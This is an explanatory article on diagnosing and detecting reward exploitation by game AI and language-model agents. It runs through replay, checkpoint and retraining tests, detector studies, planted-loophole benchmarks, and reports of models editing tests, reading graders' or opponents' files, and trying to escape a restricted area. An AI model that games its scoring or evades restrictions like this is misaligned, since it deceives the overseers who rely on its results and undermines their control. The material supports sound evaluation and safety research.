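Sometimes an agent behaves strangely because it hasn't learned the game yet. In OpenAI Five's first games, the characters wandered aimlessly around the map. Recognisable tactics appeared after several hours of training, and after several days the networks consistently used basic human strategies. An agent that hasn't learned the game earns little reward, unlike one that successfully exploits its reward function.

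It can be hard to tell whether an agent has learned anything. OpenAI warned that an agent pressing buttons at random in the Atari game H.E.R.O. could easily pass for one in the early stages of learning, so it recommended always comparing a trained agent with a random one.

If the reward is still rising, more training may be enough. A flat reward curve is harder to interpret. OpenAI trained a one-against-one Dota agent with rewards only for winning and losing, and its progress levelled off somewhat partway through, but it eventually reached a semi-professional standard. More training may not help if the program never makes the agent explore. Nikanjam and colleagues describe an agent for CartPole, a simple balancing task, that got stuck at a mediocre score because it always took the action its network rated highest. The accepted fix was to add some random actions.

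Longer training can also turn a clumsy agent into an exploiter, as it did in hide-and-seek.

### Telling the causes apart

The table gives the typical pattern for each cause. As Gou and Lu's experiments suggest, a minor bug may barely affect the reward curve.

| Cause | Expected reward curve | Expected behaviour in new levels | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited flawed reward | High or rising, while progress on the intended task stalls or falls | The same trick wherever conditions allow it | Change the reward and retrain |
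| Wrong observations | Often low, but may look normal | The same blind spot wherever the missing information matters | Correct the observations and retrain |
| Faulty episode endings | Often lower or less steady, but may look normal | Poor long-term choices, such as leaving safe cover | Separate time limits from real endings and retrain |
| Reversed reward sign | Rises as the code computes it, falls under the intended reward | Skilful pursuit of what the designers wanted to prevent | Correct the sign and retrain |
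| Goal misgeneralisation | High in training, lower in new levels | Competent pursuit of the wrong goal | Vary the training levels and retrain |
| Imitation | None, unless reinforcement learning follows | Like the recorded players in familiar situations, unreliable in others | Change the recordings and retrain |
| Too little training | Low and often still rising | Clumsy in old and new levels alike | Train for longer and check that the agent explores |

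## Which tests show whether learning produced the behaviour?

People who have a game's code and training records can test experimentally whether learning produced a behaviour. Six tests provide most of the evidence, and it makes sense to start with the ones that take the least effort because they may make the others unnecessary. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, similarly recommends testing the environment and checking how the code logs rewards and actions before changing the learning algorithm.

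Suppose the computer-controlled drivers in a racing game have begun to pass through a barrier that should be solid. The studio wants to know whether they learned to do it.

### 1. Look for a learner

The behaviour can be learned reward exploitation only if four things exist:

- **Weights:** stored numbers that affect what the driver does.
- **An objective:** a reward or fitness function.
- **An update path:** code that changes the weights according to the objective.
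- **Control:** some influence of the weights over the action in question.

If the drivers never had weights or an update path, they learned nothing, and the studio has an ordinary bug to fix. If they have weights but nobody trained them on a reward, they probably learned by imitation. Finding all four shows only that exploitation is possible.

Someone who searches only for neural networks can easily miss other learning systems. Spronck and colleagues built a dynamic scripting system that stored what it learned as weights on hand-written rules, which could be mistaken for an ordinary table of settings. The code that updates learned values may also exist only at the studio, so its absence from the released game is weak evidence against learning.

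Control is the hardest of the four to check. The network may propose one steering angle while another part of the program, such as a driving aid that keeps cars on the road, executes a different one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends logging both the proposed and the executed action. If the log shows that the driving aid steered the car into the barrier, the aid is the most likely cause, but the network may still have learned to get into positions where the aid takes over. The StarCraft agents in Dharna and colleagues' collection did something similar when they walked out of the area where they had control and left the fighting to the game's scripted AI.

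### 2. Compare the dates

The studio next lines up the dates of code changes, training runs and sightings of the behaviour. Several patterns are possible:

- **The behaviour is older than any trained driver.** Training did not start it.
- **It began with a new policy, and the game code stayed the same.** Training is the main suspect. The barrier may have had a gap for years before a driver found it, so an old bug is no argument against learning.
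- **It began with a code change, and the policy stayed frozen.** The code is the main suspect. Training may still have contributed, because drivers that had always clipped the barrier would start going through it as soon as somebody broke it.
- **Code and policy changed in the same update.** The dates can't separate them.
- **Neither changed.** The drivers may have met a new situation. Rachum and colleagues plan to include such a case in their benchmark: a cooling controller that trains on summer weather and then has to work in winter, with no bug in its code.

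Testers may first notice a behaviour long after it first occurs. If drivers go through the barrier in 1 race in 1,000, a tester who watches 100 races has about a 90% chance of never seeing it happen. Reports can also jump when one player posts a video and others start looking, even if the behaviour is no more common than before.

This comparison requires knowing which version of the game each policy trained in. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises saving the settings, the random seed, the environment's version and the exact code revision with every training run. A studio that kept only the finished policy may have to skip this comparison.

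### 3. Replay the inputs

In a replay test, investigators choose a race in which a car went through the barrier. They restore its starting state, including the random seed that determines the game's chance events, and switch off the network. Then they feed the recorded steering, throttle and braking back into the game, frame by frame.

If the car goes through the barrier again when the recorded inputs are replayed, the game's code can produce the effect from those inputs alone, and the studio has an environment bug to fix. The result doesn't explain why the driver chose those inputs. An agent that had trained for months to hit the barrier and a person who hit it by accident could leave identical recordings.

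If the car bounces off, the network's software may have contributed, or the replay may have been inaccurate. Small differences can change the outcome. When Chrabaszcz and colleagues began each Q\*bert game with a random number of idle actions, up to 30, the same network failed to trigger the scoring glitch in most games. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* reports that the glitch occurs when the player solves the first level in a specific sequence. Feeding that sequence to the game without the network would test whether the sequence alone triggers the glitch.

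A recording can also omit the event that caused the behaviour. The pointer error in Elite Dangerous occurred when one player's computer took over a ship from another's, so replaying only the pilot's controls on a single machine would have produced an ordinary gun. To catch incomplete recordings, investigators can first replay some normal races and check that every car finishes where it did originally. That check would miss an omitted event that occurs only in the abnormal races, so they should also record network messages and any other outside input to the game.

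When exact replay is impossible, a short script can take the agent's place, for example by driving at the barrier from every angle in one-degree steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests checking whether a scripted policy can reproduce anything impossible that an agent does. It also suggests running simple policies before any training, including one that acts at random, one that does nothing and one that is deliberately bad. If they produce impossible results, the environment is wrong.

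When a game stops progressing, random play can help show whether the game is faulty or the agent has failed to learn a necessary action. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) reports that some Atari games got stuck forever even when an agent acted at random, which points to a fault in the game or emulator. In other cases, the game was waiting for the player to press the fire button, which the trained agent did not do but a random agent would soon do by chance. The researchers did not count this as a bug, since a capable agent should learn to press it.

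### 4. Measure the behaviour through training

Training programs usually save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at intervals. In a checkpoint test, investigators run an untrained policy, several early checkpoints and several late ones in the same version of the game, from the same starting positions, and count how often each policy goes through the barrier.

A flat rate during training suggests that training did not strengthen the behaviour. If the untrained policy already does it often, the bug is easy to trigger without learning. A rise from almost nothing means that something about training made the behaviour more common, though not necessarily the reward. If the rate later falls, the agent may have found a better strategy, or its opponents may have learned a defence.

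The checkpoints have to cover enough of the training. In Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek experiment, box surfing appeared only after 380 million games. A team that compared the untrained policy with one saved after 100 million games would have found no surfing in either and might have wrongly ruled out learning.

A behaviour can also become more frequent because the agent has more opportunities to produce it. *Using Reinforcement Learning for Load Testing of Video Games* (2022) planted artificial bugs in two simple games, CartPole and MsPacman, and counted the episodes out of 1,000 in which different agents found them. A random agent rarely found any, partly because it lost quickly. Similarly, an untrained driver that crashes at the first corner never gets the chance to hit a barrier at the fifth. Starting every policy just before the barrier gives each one that chance.

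Investigators should count how often the behaviour occurs, because scores can mislead. In the Atari game Asterix, the emulator sent a reward of minus one million whenever the score rolled over at a million. According to *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, the recorded scores climbed to a million and then seemed to collapse, although the agent was playing almost perfectly. *First return, then explore* (2020) describes a patch for the same rollover in Montezuma's Revenge, which was needed before an agent could learn to score more than a million.

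Another test is whether the behaviour helps the agent, because an agent can use a glitch without gaining anything. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI models played games with planted loopholes. Models that read a hidden file containing the solution won more often. Planted bugs in the games' logic had mixed effects, and some gave little or no advantage to the models that triggered them.

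In the racing game, the investigators could save the game just before the barrier, continue from there once through the barrier and once around it, and compare the total reward for the rest of the race. They could also log each part of the reward separately to see where any extra points come from.

### What it means for behaviour to depend on its payoff

The four tests so far can show that a bug exists and that training made the behaviour more common. To tell whether the reward was the reason, we have to ask what would have happened under a different reward. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) make this kind of question precise in *Discovering Agents*. Roughly, they call a system an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

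By this definition, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent. It reduces the flow of water as well as anything could, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. The definition therefore separates behaviour that has a good result by accident from behaviour that exists because of its result.

Their main example is a mouse on a row of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right. The ground is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

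0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left, so that q = 0.1. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn about the change will go left.

Kenton and colleagues draw this as a causal graph with two layers. The lower layer contains the events of a single trial: the mouse's choice affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese. The upper layer contains the rule behind each event: how the mouse chooses, how slippery the ice is and where the cheese usually is. An arrow runs from one rule to another if changing the first changes the second. Arrows run from the rules for the ice and the cheese to the rule for how the mouse chooses. No arrows run the other way, because the ice does not respond to the mouse's habits.

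The graph can also show the mouse's goal. If the experimenters make the chance of cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to adjust to changes in the ice. This shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. A similar experiment on the drivers would remove any extra reward for passing through the barrier and test whether training still produced that behaviour.

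To find out whether a reward caused a behaviour, investigators have to experiment on the training process as well as on the finished policy. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes made before an agent settles on its policy from changes made afterwards, because the agent can adapt only to the earlier ones. If a mouse learned to go right to reach cheese and its policy was then frozen, it would keep going right after the cheese had moved. By their definition, a trained policy is therefore generally not an agent, but the training process is, because it would have produced a different policy if the cheese had been on the left.

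The definition also covers some cases with no machine learning. Kenton and colleagues point out that an existing thermostat would not adapt if its heater started cooling the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known this would happen. Similarly, a scripted guard would not adapt, but its programmers would have written different rules. Nobody should therefore adjust the drivers' rules by hand during a retraining test, because the investigators may then measure how the programmers adapted.

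Kenton and colleagues proved that their method recovers the correct graph under several assumptions, including that agents always find the best policy after a change. Real training often doesn't find it. Still, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) reports simulations of simple two-way decisions in which researchers could usually recover the causal structure from how an agent adapted, even when it sometimes chose the worse option. A racing game is far more complicated, so a failure to adapt there is weaker evidence.

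### 5. Patch the bug without retraining

The investigators now repair the barrier and run the same frozen policy. They should count how often cars hit the barrier at the critical angle as well as how often they get through, because a correct repair stops every car from getting through whether or not the drivers learned anything.

If the drivers keep steering at the barrier and crashing after the patch, the approach is part of their policy, and the bug let the cars through. If cars still get through, the team fixed the wrong bug or there is more than one. If the drivers immediately stop steering at the barrier, the patch may have changed something they can observe, such as the barrier's recorded position. A network with memory might also hit the barrier once and avoid it for the rest of the race.

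This test cannot distinguish a learned habit from a scripted one. A scripted driver with a badly placed waypoint would keep hitting the repaired barrier, just as a frozen network would, because neither adapts. To tell them apart, investigators have to find out whether a learning algorithm trained the driver.

If a problem disappears after a patch and retraining, that doesn't show it was only a bug. Once the studio patches the barrier and retrains the drivers, we would expect them to stop approaching it even if they had been exploiting it, because the approach no longer earns a reward.

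Some repairs change the bug and the incentive at once. *First return, then explore* used a version of Montezuma's Revenge in which a bug stopped the agent from reaching the next level on its last life. Losing a life carried no penalty, so one version of the agent learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return quickly to a room's entrance. The researchers avoided the bug by ending the game at the first death, which also made sacrificing a life useless. Someone who saw only the result could not tell which change had altered the agent's behaviour.

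### 6. Retrain under four conditions

The most informative test is to train new drivers while changing one suspected cause at a time. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023) traces reward hacking in simulated tests to two sources, the simulator and the reward function. Changing neither, either one, or both gives four training conditions.

The reward change should be as small as possible. For example, the team could stop counting distance that a car gains by going through the barrier and leave the rest of the reward unchanged. In every condition, the team counts strikes at the critical angle rather than cars that get through, since no car can get through a repaired barrier.

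| Conditions in which the behaviour returns | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only when nothing changes | The exploit needs both the bug and the reward, and removing either stops it |
| Whenever the original reward is in place, with or without the bug | The reward favours the behaviour, and the bug is incidental |
| Whenever the bug is in place, with or without the reward change | The bug matters, but the suspected part of the reward does not |
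| All four | The cause is something else, such as faulty observations |
| None | Training missed the behaviour by chance, ended too early or did not reproduce the original setup |

The third pattern can also arise when the reward change leaves another incentive for the shortcut in place. If the drivers no longer earn points for the distance they skip but still earn a bonus for winning, the shortcut may remain worthwhile. The team should recalculate the reward for each route before ruling out the reward as the cause.

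In a stricter version of the test, the team moves the payoff, as the experimenters moved the cheese. They repair the first barrier and open a similar gap in another. If newly trained drivers then head for the second barrier, an odd steering habit becomes a much less likely explanation for the behaviour at the first.

Each condition needs several training runs with different random seeds, because one run may miss an exploit by chance. Only one of Chrabaszcz and colleagues' three main runs on Q\*bert found the scoring glitch. If each run has a one-in-three chance of finding an exploit, a useless patch still has a two-in-three chance of appearing to work when tested with a single run. The chance that every run misses the exploit falls to about 13% with five runs and about 4% with eight.

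Training also has to last long enough. In a variant of their experiment, Baker and colleagues had the hiders protect food from the seekers. After about 70 billion samples of experience, the hiders learned to push the seekers into a corner and trap them there with boxes. The hiders received a penalty for going near the walls, but only after the preparation phase. When the researchers removed the penalty, the trick appeared after 35 billion samples. When they applied it throughout the game, the trick took 140 billion. A team that had stopped the last experiment at 70 billion might have wrongly concluded that the longer penalty had prevented the trick rather than delayed it.

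A change can also remove a behaviour for reasons unrelated to its payoff. Baker and colleagues found that agents went through all six stages of strategy when their training worlds had randomly placed walls and rooms. When the researchers removed these and kept everything else the same, the agents reached only four stages and never learned to surf, even though the physics still allowed it. The researchers attribute the lost stages to the reduced variety of the training worlds. The team should therefore check that drivers in all four conditions can still race well.

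### A worked diagnosis

Suppose the drivers earn one point per metre of progress along the track, and going through the barrier skips a 300-metre loop. The reward code counts the skipped distance, so the driver gains 300 points at once.

The first three tests give clear results. A trained network controls the steering. The gap in the barrier is two years old, but the first sightings of a car going through it came just after the studio released a new policy. The car goes through again when the studio replays the run with the network switched off. So the environment has a real bug, which a learned policy may be exploiting.

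In the checkpoint test, the untrained policy goes through the barrier in 1 of 1,000 episodes, and the final policy does so in 900 of 1,000. If the rate were still 1 in 1,000, that result would be practically impossible, so training, or something that changed along with it, made the behaviour far more common.

Part of that increase is just better driving. Suppose the untrained cars reach the barrier in only 10 of the 1,000 episodes and go through once, while the trained cars reach it every time. The rate per episode has risen 900-fold, but this breaks down into

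100 (more chances) × 9 (more passes per chance) = 900.

One pass in ten chances is also too little data for a reliable rate, so the team runs each policy for 1,000 more episodes that start just before the barrier. The untrained policy goes through 30 times and the trained one 900 times, so having more chances can't explain the whole difference.

The rate of 900 passes in 1,000 episodes still doesn't prove that the 300 points were the reason, because other causes could produce the same rate. The training code may have left the barrier out of the drivers' observations, so that they steer along the shortest line as if it weren't there. They may also have begun by copying players who used the gap.

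Next the team repairs the barrier and reruns the frozen policy. The drivers hit the barrier and crash in 890 of 1,000 episodes. Driving at the barrier is part of their policy, but this test doesn't distinguish between the possible reasons for it either.

The team then trains five new policies under each condition and tests every one on 1,000 episodes.

| Condition | Episodes with a strike at the critical angle, by training run |
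|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 912, 887, 4, 903, 895 |
| Only the reward changed | 2, 0, 1, 1, 3 |
| Only the bug repaired | 1, 0, 2, 1, 0 |
| Both changed | 0, 1, 1, 2, 1 |

The behaviour returned in four of the five runs with the original reward and bug, and in none of the other 15. Drivers that couldn't see the barrier would probably have kept hitting it without the extra points. The best explanation is that the bug let cars skip part of the track, the reward gave them extra points for doing so, and training reinforced the behaviour.

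Twenty training runs would occupy one machine for ten days if each took 12 hours, as a full run did for the *FC 25* goalkeeper. A studio with less time could run only the first two conditions, which test the reward directly.

### How much one result should change the diagnosis

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a test result should change the team's confidence. In terms of odds, it is

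odds after the test = odds before the test × P(result | exploitation) / P(result | rival cause).

How likely the result would be if the drivers were exploiting the reward, divided by how likely it would be under the rival explanation, measures the strength of the evidence.

Suppose the team starts with odds of 2 to 1 in favour of exploitation over another learned cause, such as faulty observations. The 900 passes were about equally likely under both, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the odds stay close to 2 to 1. The passes are strong evidence that training mattered, but they give the team almost no help in deciding between the two causes.

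Now take a single new training run in which only the reward changes and the behaviour disappears. If the drivers had been exploiting the reward, the team would expect this with a probability of perhaps 0.9, allowing for some payoff that it overlooked. Under the rival cause, the reward change should make no difference. But one in five runs missed the behaviour even when nothing had changed, so the probability is about 0.2. The new odds are

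2 × 0.9 / 0.2 = 9,

or 9 to 1, which is a probability of 90%.

Multiplying the evidence again for each of the other four runs is valid only if the runs are independent. If they were, and the rival cause were correct, the chance that all five would miss the behaviour would be 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003. The odds would then exceed 5,000 to 1.

This estimate is too high, because all five runs share the same reward change. If that change made the drivers avoid that side of the track, they would miss the barrier in every run even if the rival cause were the true one. If the team gives such a side effect a 5% chance, the probability of five misses under the rival cause is about 0.05, and the odds come to about 36 to 1, or 97%. Running more seeds would hardly raise that figure. The team would learn more by checking how the new drivers take the corner, or by moving the payoff to another barrier.

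## Can reward exploitation be detected automatically?

Replaying, patching and retraining all require somebody to notice the behaviour first. But a studio that trains its drivers overnight may produce thousands of races that nobody watches, so researchers have built programs that search training records for signs of exploitation. These detectors help people decide which episodes to review, and some can establish that an agent used a particular loophole. They can't show why the agent used it, so a retraining test is still needed to find that out.

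### Comparing the reward with the intended task

One design automates the comparison that revealed the boat's reward exploitation in CoastRunners. The program records the reward and a separate measure of what the designers wanted, learns how the two are usually related, and raises an alarm when they diverge.

A bug in the Atari game Riverraid shows what such a detector could catch. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) rewarded a plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's own score as the true measure. Some agents found a simulator fault that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game kept running, which earned them a high reward for surviving peacefully. A stationary plane passes no checkpoints, so its score should have stayed low and triggered the detector.

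The design depends on a good measure of the intended task. Win rate, for example, would not have exposed the StarCraft agents that left their battles to the built-in AI.

In programming tasks, researchers often use hidden tests as the separate measure. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents coding problems that they could cheat on by hard-coding the answers to visible tests or by editing the test files. They compared three detectors with human review: hidden tests, a check for edited test files, and a language model that judged the agent's work. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests added very little. This result may not carry over to game AI, because a language model can find a hard-coded answer by reading the program, but a neural driver's weights are only numbers.

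### Flagging unusual policies

A team without a measure of performance on the intended task can look for policies that behave differently from one it trusts. In 2022 Pan and colleagues proposed this as a standard research problem. They supplied a trusted policy that people had verified as acceptable, and a set of unknown policies to classify as acceptable or problematic.

Their detectors run the unknown policy and stop at regular intervals to ask what the trusted policy would have done in the same situation. One way to measure the disagreement is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

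JSD = ½ Σ P(a) log₂[P(a)/M(a)] + ½ Σ Q(a) log₂[Q(a)/M(a)].

P(a) is the probability that the unknown policy takes action a, Q(a) is the same for the trusted policy, and M(a) is the average of the two. The divergence is 0 if the policies agree exactly and 1 if they never choose the same action. For example, if the trusted policy would join a motorway with probability 0.9 and wait with probability 0.1, and the unknown policy would join with probability 0.1 and wait with probability 0.9, the divergence is about 0.53. The detector combines the divergences from a whole run into one anomaly score.

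Pan and colleagues tested three detectors on five tasks in traffic control and epidemic policy. They measured how often each detector gave a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing would score 50%. The results ranged from 45% to 89%, and every detector fell below 60% on at least one task.

One of the weak results came from an obvious case of exploitation. The reward was the average speed of traffic where a side road joins a motorway, and the true goal was short journeys. Large networks learned to keep the motorway fast by stopping the joining cars completely. The two detectors that averaged the disagreement over a run scored 53% and 55% on this task. The third, which used the gap between the largest and smallest disagreement, scored 71%.

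Detection would probably be harder in real use. Each task had only 10 to 23 policies, one of the researchers labelled them by their true reward, and the team left out the ambiguous ones. Comparing a policy with a trusted one can also mislead, because an unusual policy may just be a better one. A racing AI that finds a faster legal line will differ from the trusted driver too. And if the trusted driver already cuts through the barrier, a new driver that does the same will look normal.

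### Six detectors and 15,247 episodes

A larger study, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), combined both designs. It analysed 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments and five learning algorithms. The environments were five Atari games, four simulated robots, three grid worlds and three that the team built to provoke exploitation. The team revised the paper in January 2026 and renamed it *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, but the results below are from the July 2025 version.

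Shihab and colleagues wrote one detector for each of six categories:

- **Specification gaming:** the ratio of reward to the true objective departs from its usual value.
- **Proxy optimisation:** the correlation between the two drops by more than 0.5.
- **Objective misalignment:** the agent's sequences of three actions are improbable compared with normal play.
- **Exploitation patterns**, meaning the use of environment bugs: the score lies far outside its usual range.
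- **Reward tampering:** the rewards have a strange statistical pattern, such as sudden jumps.
- **Wireheading**, in which an agent alters how its own reward is processed: checksums or system calls reveal interference.

Together, the detectors caught 81.7% of real cases (recall), and 78.4% of their alarms were correct (precision). For environment bugs alone, recall was 79.8% and precision was 75.1%.

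These figures rest on 2,156 episodes, about a seventh of the total. Three experts labelled those episodes, agreed closely, and found exploitation in 21.3% of them. Labelling the other 13,091 by hand would have cost too much, so Shihab and colleagues counted an episode as exploitation if at least three of the six detectors flagged it. They acknowledge that labels based on the detectors' votes can't be used to measure the detectors' accuracy, and they treat the patterns in the larger set as exploratory. The accuracy of about 80% therefore applies only to the episodes the experts labelled, not to all 15,000.

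The study gives some reason to compare behavior with the intended task rather than search for anything unusual. The team removed detectors one at a time. Removing either of the two that use the true objective lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.80 to about 0.76, while removing any other detector lowered it by 0.013 or less. A general-purpose anomaly detector, a neural network that learned to reconstruct normal episodes and flagged those it reconstructed badly, reached an F1 score of only 0.70.

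But defining the true objectives took a lot of work. Five experts proposed definitions for each environment and rated them over three rounds to reach agreement. A game studio would have to do something similar for every character, and its designers may not agree on what good play looks like.

### Why most alarms may be false

A detector's precision depends on how common exploitation is. Suppose 2% of a studio's 10,000 training episodes are exploits, and a detector flags 80% of the exploits and 5% of the rest. It flags 160 of the 200 exploits and 490 of the 9,800 other episodes, so only 160 of its 650 alarms, about one in four, are correct.

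In general, if p is the share of episodes that are exploits, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = pr / [pr + (1 − p)f].

The table keeps the recall at 80% and varies the other two numbers.

| Share of episodes that are exploits | Correct alarms, if 5% of honest episodes are flagged | Correct alarms, if 1% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7% | 29% |
| 2% | 25% | 62% |
| 10% | 64% | 90% |
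| 20% | 80% | 95% |

Exploitation occurred in 21.3% of the episodes Shihab and colleagues studied, and their detectors' precision and recall imply that about 6% of episodes without exploitation were also flagged. If those error rates stayed the same in a game where only 2% of episodes were exploits, precision would fall from 78% to about 21%.

Exploitation may well be rarer in practice than in tests designed to study it. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest language models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat during complex tasks. As cheating becomes rarer, a larger share of a detector's alarms will be false.

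A detector can save a lot of work even if most of its alarms are false. The 650 flagged episodes would be expected to contain 160 exploits, compared with 13 in 650 episodes picked at random. Learned exploits also tend to repeat. If a driver has learned to go through a barrier, the resulting alarms will cluster at the same corner, whereas false alarms are more likely to be scattered. A team can group the alarms and watch a few from each group.

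The team can also judge whole policies instead of single episodes. With the detector above, a policy that exploits a bug in 90% of its episodes would set off about 73 alarms in 100 episodes, and an average non-exploiting policy would set off five. That difference is much clearer evidence than a single alarm, although a non-exploiting policy with an odd driving style might trigger the same false alarm in every race.

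Published "false-positive rates" can measure two different things. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) used fixed rules to search the command logs of language models working on office-style computing tasks. One rule, for example, flagged any attempt to read the grader's private files. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand, found three false alarms, and called this a false-positive rate of 6%. That 6% is the share of alarms that were wrong, whereas the f in the formula is the share of honest runs that cause an alarm, which can be far smaller or larger.

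Thaman also checked 50 unflagged runs and found no missed exploits. This suggests that missed exploits are not common, but the sample is too small to rule out rare ones. If 2% of unflagged runs contained an exploit, a sample of 50 would still have about a 36% chance of containing none.

### Stress-testing the score

A team can test the program that scores the agent rather than the agent itself. The team can feed the program play that deserves no credit and check whether the program gives any, or change details that shouldn't matter and check whether the score stays the same. These tests can reveal a loophole before any agent has used it.

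In *Avalon-M1* (November 2026), Zarov, Course and colleagues at General Reasoning describe an unusually large audit of this kind. The company trained language models to work in teams across 147 environments. Few of these were ordinary games, and many required the team to write a program, such as a database or an emulator. Every one to three days, the researchers searched the records of 10,000 to 100,000 sessions for crashes, impossible rewards, attempts to read the grader's files, and suspicious clusters of scores. They also rebuilt the output of the three best-scoring sessions in each environment and checked what it did.

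One cluster of identical scores came from an environment where agents had to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers. A program that printed "error" for every input scored 28.74, three-quarters of the best legitimate result, because many of the test cases were supposed to fail. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended on exactly that score. Zarov and colleagues now recommend checking that an agent that does nothing, or always gives the same answer, scores about zero. A racing game studio could similarly check that a parked car scores about zero.

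A stress test can miss an exploit if it changes too little. In another environment, agents had to produce a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. One team of agents ran an existing compiler on the public test programs and stored the results in a table. To catch such tables, the environment scored submissions on altered copies of the programs, but only names and spacing were changed. The table lookup ignored both, so it matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. When the researchers rewrote the programs more thoroughly, the table failed on 98.6% of them.

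Over the whole run the researchers merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories, but many of the problems were ordinary software bugs rather than exploits. The most common problem, found in 60 environments, was that some form of the reference answer leaked to the model. Faults that killed sessions affected 49 environments, and others had broken tasks or graders that marked good work wrongly. Ordinary bugs still matter to training because, as Zarov and colleagues point out, if a grader fails and returns a zero, the learning algorithm treats that zero as a real result.

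The audit also confirms that closing one loophole may lead agents to exploit another. After the researchers removed solutions from the history of some coding projects, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the solutions from the internet. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. The researchers first found many kinds of exploit in the training records rather than by reviewing the code, so they needed to watch the agents as well as test the scoring.

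### Planting a bug on purpose

Detectors would be more reliable if investigators knew in advance what to look for. For *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, published in May 2026, researchers planted the loopholes themselves. They gave language models a simulated file system and 21 text games, 13 for one player and eight for two. Each single-player game had a hidden file containing the solution, and five also had a bug in their rules, which the model could read as code. In the two-player games, a model could find and read its opponent's instructions or write new text into them. A program recorded every use of a planted loophole, so no human or language model had to judge what had happened.

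Twelve models each played five sequences of three games in every environment. The researchers counted a sequence as a hack if the model used a loophole in any of its three games.

| Planted loophole | Number of games | Average hack rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden solution | 13 | 12.7% | 0% to 56.3% |
| Bug in the rules | 5 | 34.8% | 8% to 50% |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | 8 | 17.5% | 0% to 60% |
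| Editing the opponent's instructions | 8 | 3.8% | 0% to 31.4% |

The average across the four kinds was 17.2%. The bugs had by far the highest rate, but they are the hardest to interpret. In the puzzle Tower of Hanoi, players move disks between pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The planted bug allowed this illegal move. The detector would flag a model that read the code and used the bug to finish faster, but it would also flag one that had lost track of the disks. The researchers acknowledge that a less capable model may trigger a bug by accident, and that a model may open a file out of curiosity.

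Their results suggest that this probably happened. Gemma 4 31B, which had the lowest win rate in games without hacks, triggered the planted bugs in 36% of sequences and never used the other loopholes, which is roughly the pattern accidents would produce. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which won more often, triggered the bugs in only 8% of sequences, but its rates for reading and for editing the opponent's instructions were each above 30%.

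The researchers argue that most hacks were deliberate. They quote reasoning in which models acknowledged the rules before breaking them, and they report that a model that had hacked once nearly always did so again. But they measured repetition only in the word game Wordle, where the hack was to open a file containing the hidden solution. A model is less likely to do that by accident than to make an illegal move, so the result tells us little about the bugs. A better test would be to have the same models play the original Tower of Hanoi, where the illegal move can't work, and count how often they attempt it. If they attempt it about as often as in the buggy version, the bug probably didn't make them more likely to try.

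Planted bugs also can't reveal faults the studio doesn't know about, and how often a model exploits one kind of loophole is a poor guide to how often it will exploit another. CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety, hides answer files in ten kinds of task. According to 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*, Anthropic's model Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of the game tasks but in all of the tasks that involved writing complex reports.

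### Language models that exploit an unfamiliar game

The agent that steered the boat in CoastRunners trained on the game it exploited, but a language model can exploit a game it has never trained on, and its weights don't change while it plays.

The best-known examples come from Palisade Research's 2025 chess experiments. The models had access to the game's code, and some reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before acting, gamed the task instead of simply playing chess. According to Thaman, these included o1-preview and DeepSeek R1. In *Winning at All Cost* (2025), language models faced noughts and crosses under several prompts. Some proposed code that declared their own side the winner or replaced the opponent's program with one that never moved. They could not run the code, so this is evidence only of what they would suggest.

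A detector can establish that a model edited a file or used a planted bug. It is harder to establish whether the model learned to do so, because "learned" could mean at least three things.

Rewards in earlier training may have strengthened a general habit of looking for loopholes. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models in eight settings, such as a sales job with an unreachable quota. The later model in each pair was produced by training the earlier one further, partly with reinforcement learning. In every pair, the later model exploited its task more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The increase was much larger in coding settings, which resembled some of the training, than in other settings. Exame's *Quando a IA trapaceia* (2026) describes a more direct experiment, in which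 Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks with known loopholes. The model learned to exploit them, and in simulated security tests it also tried to obtain credentials and escape from a restricted area.

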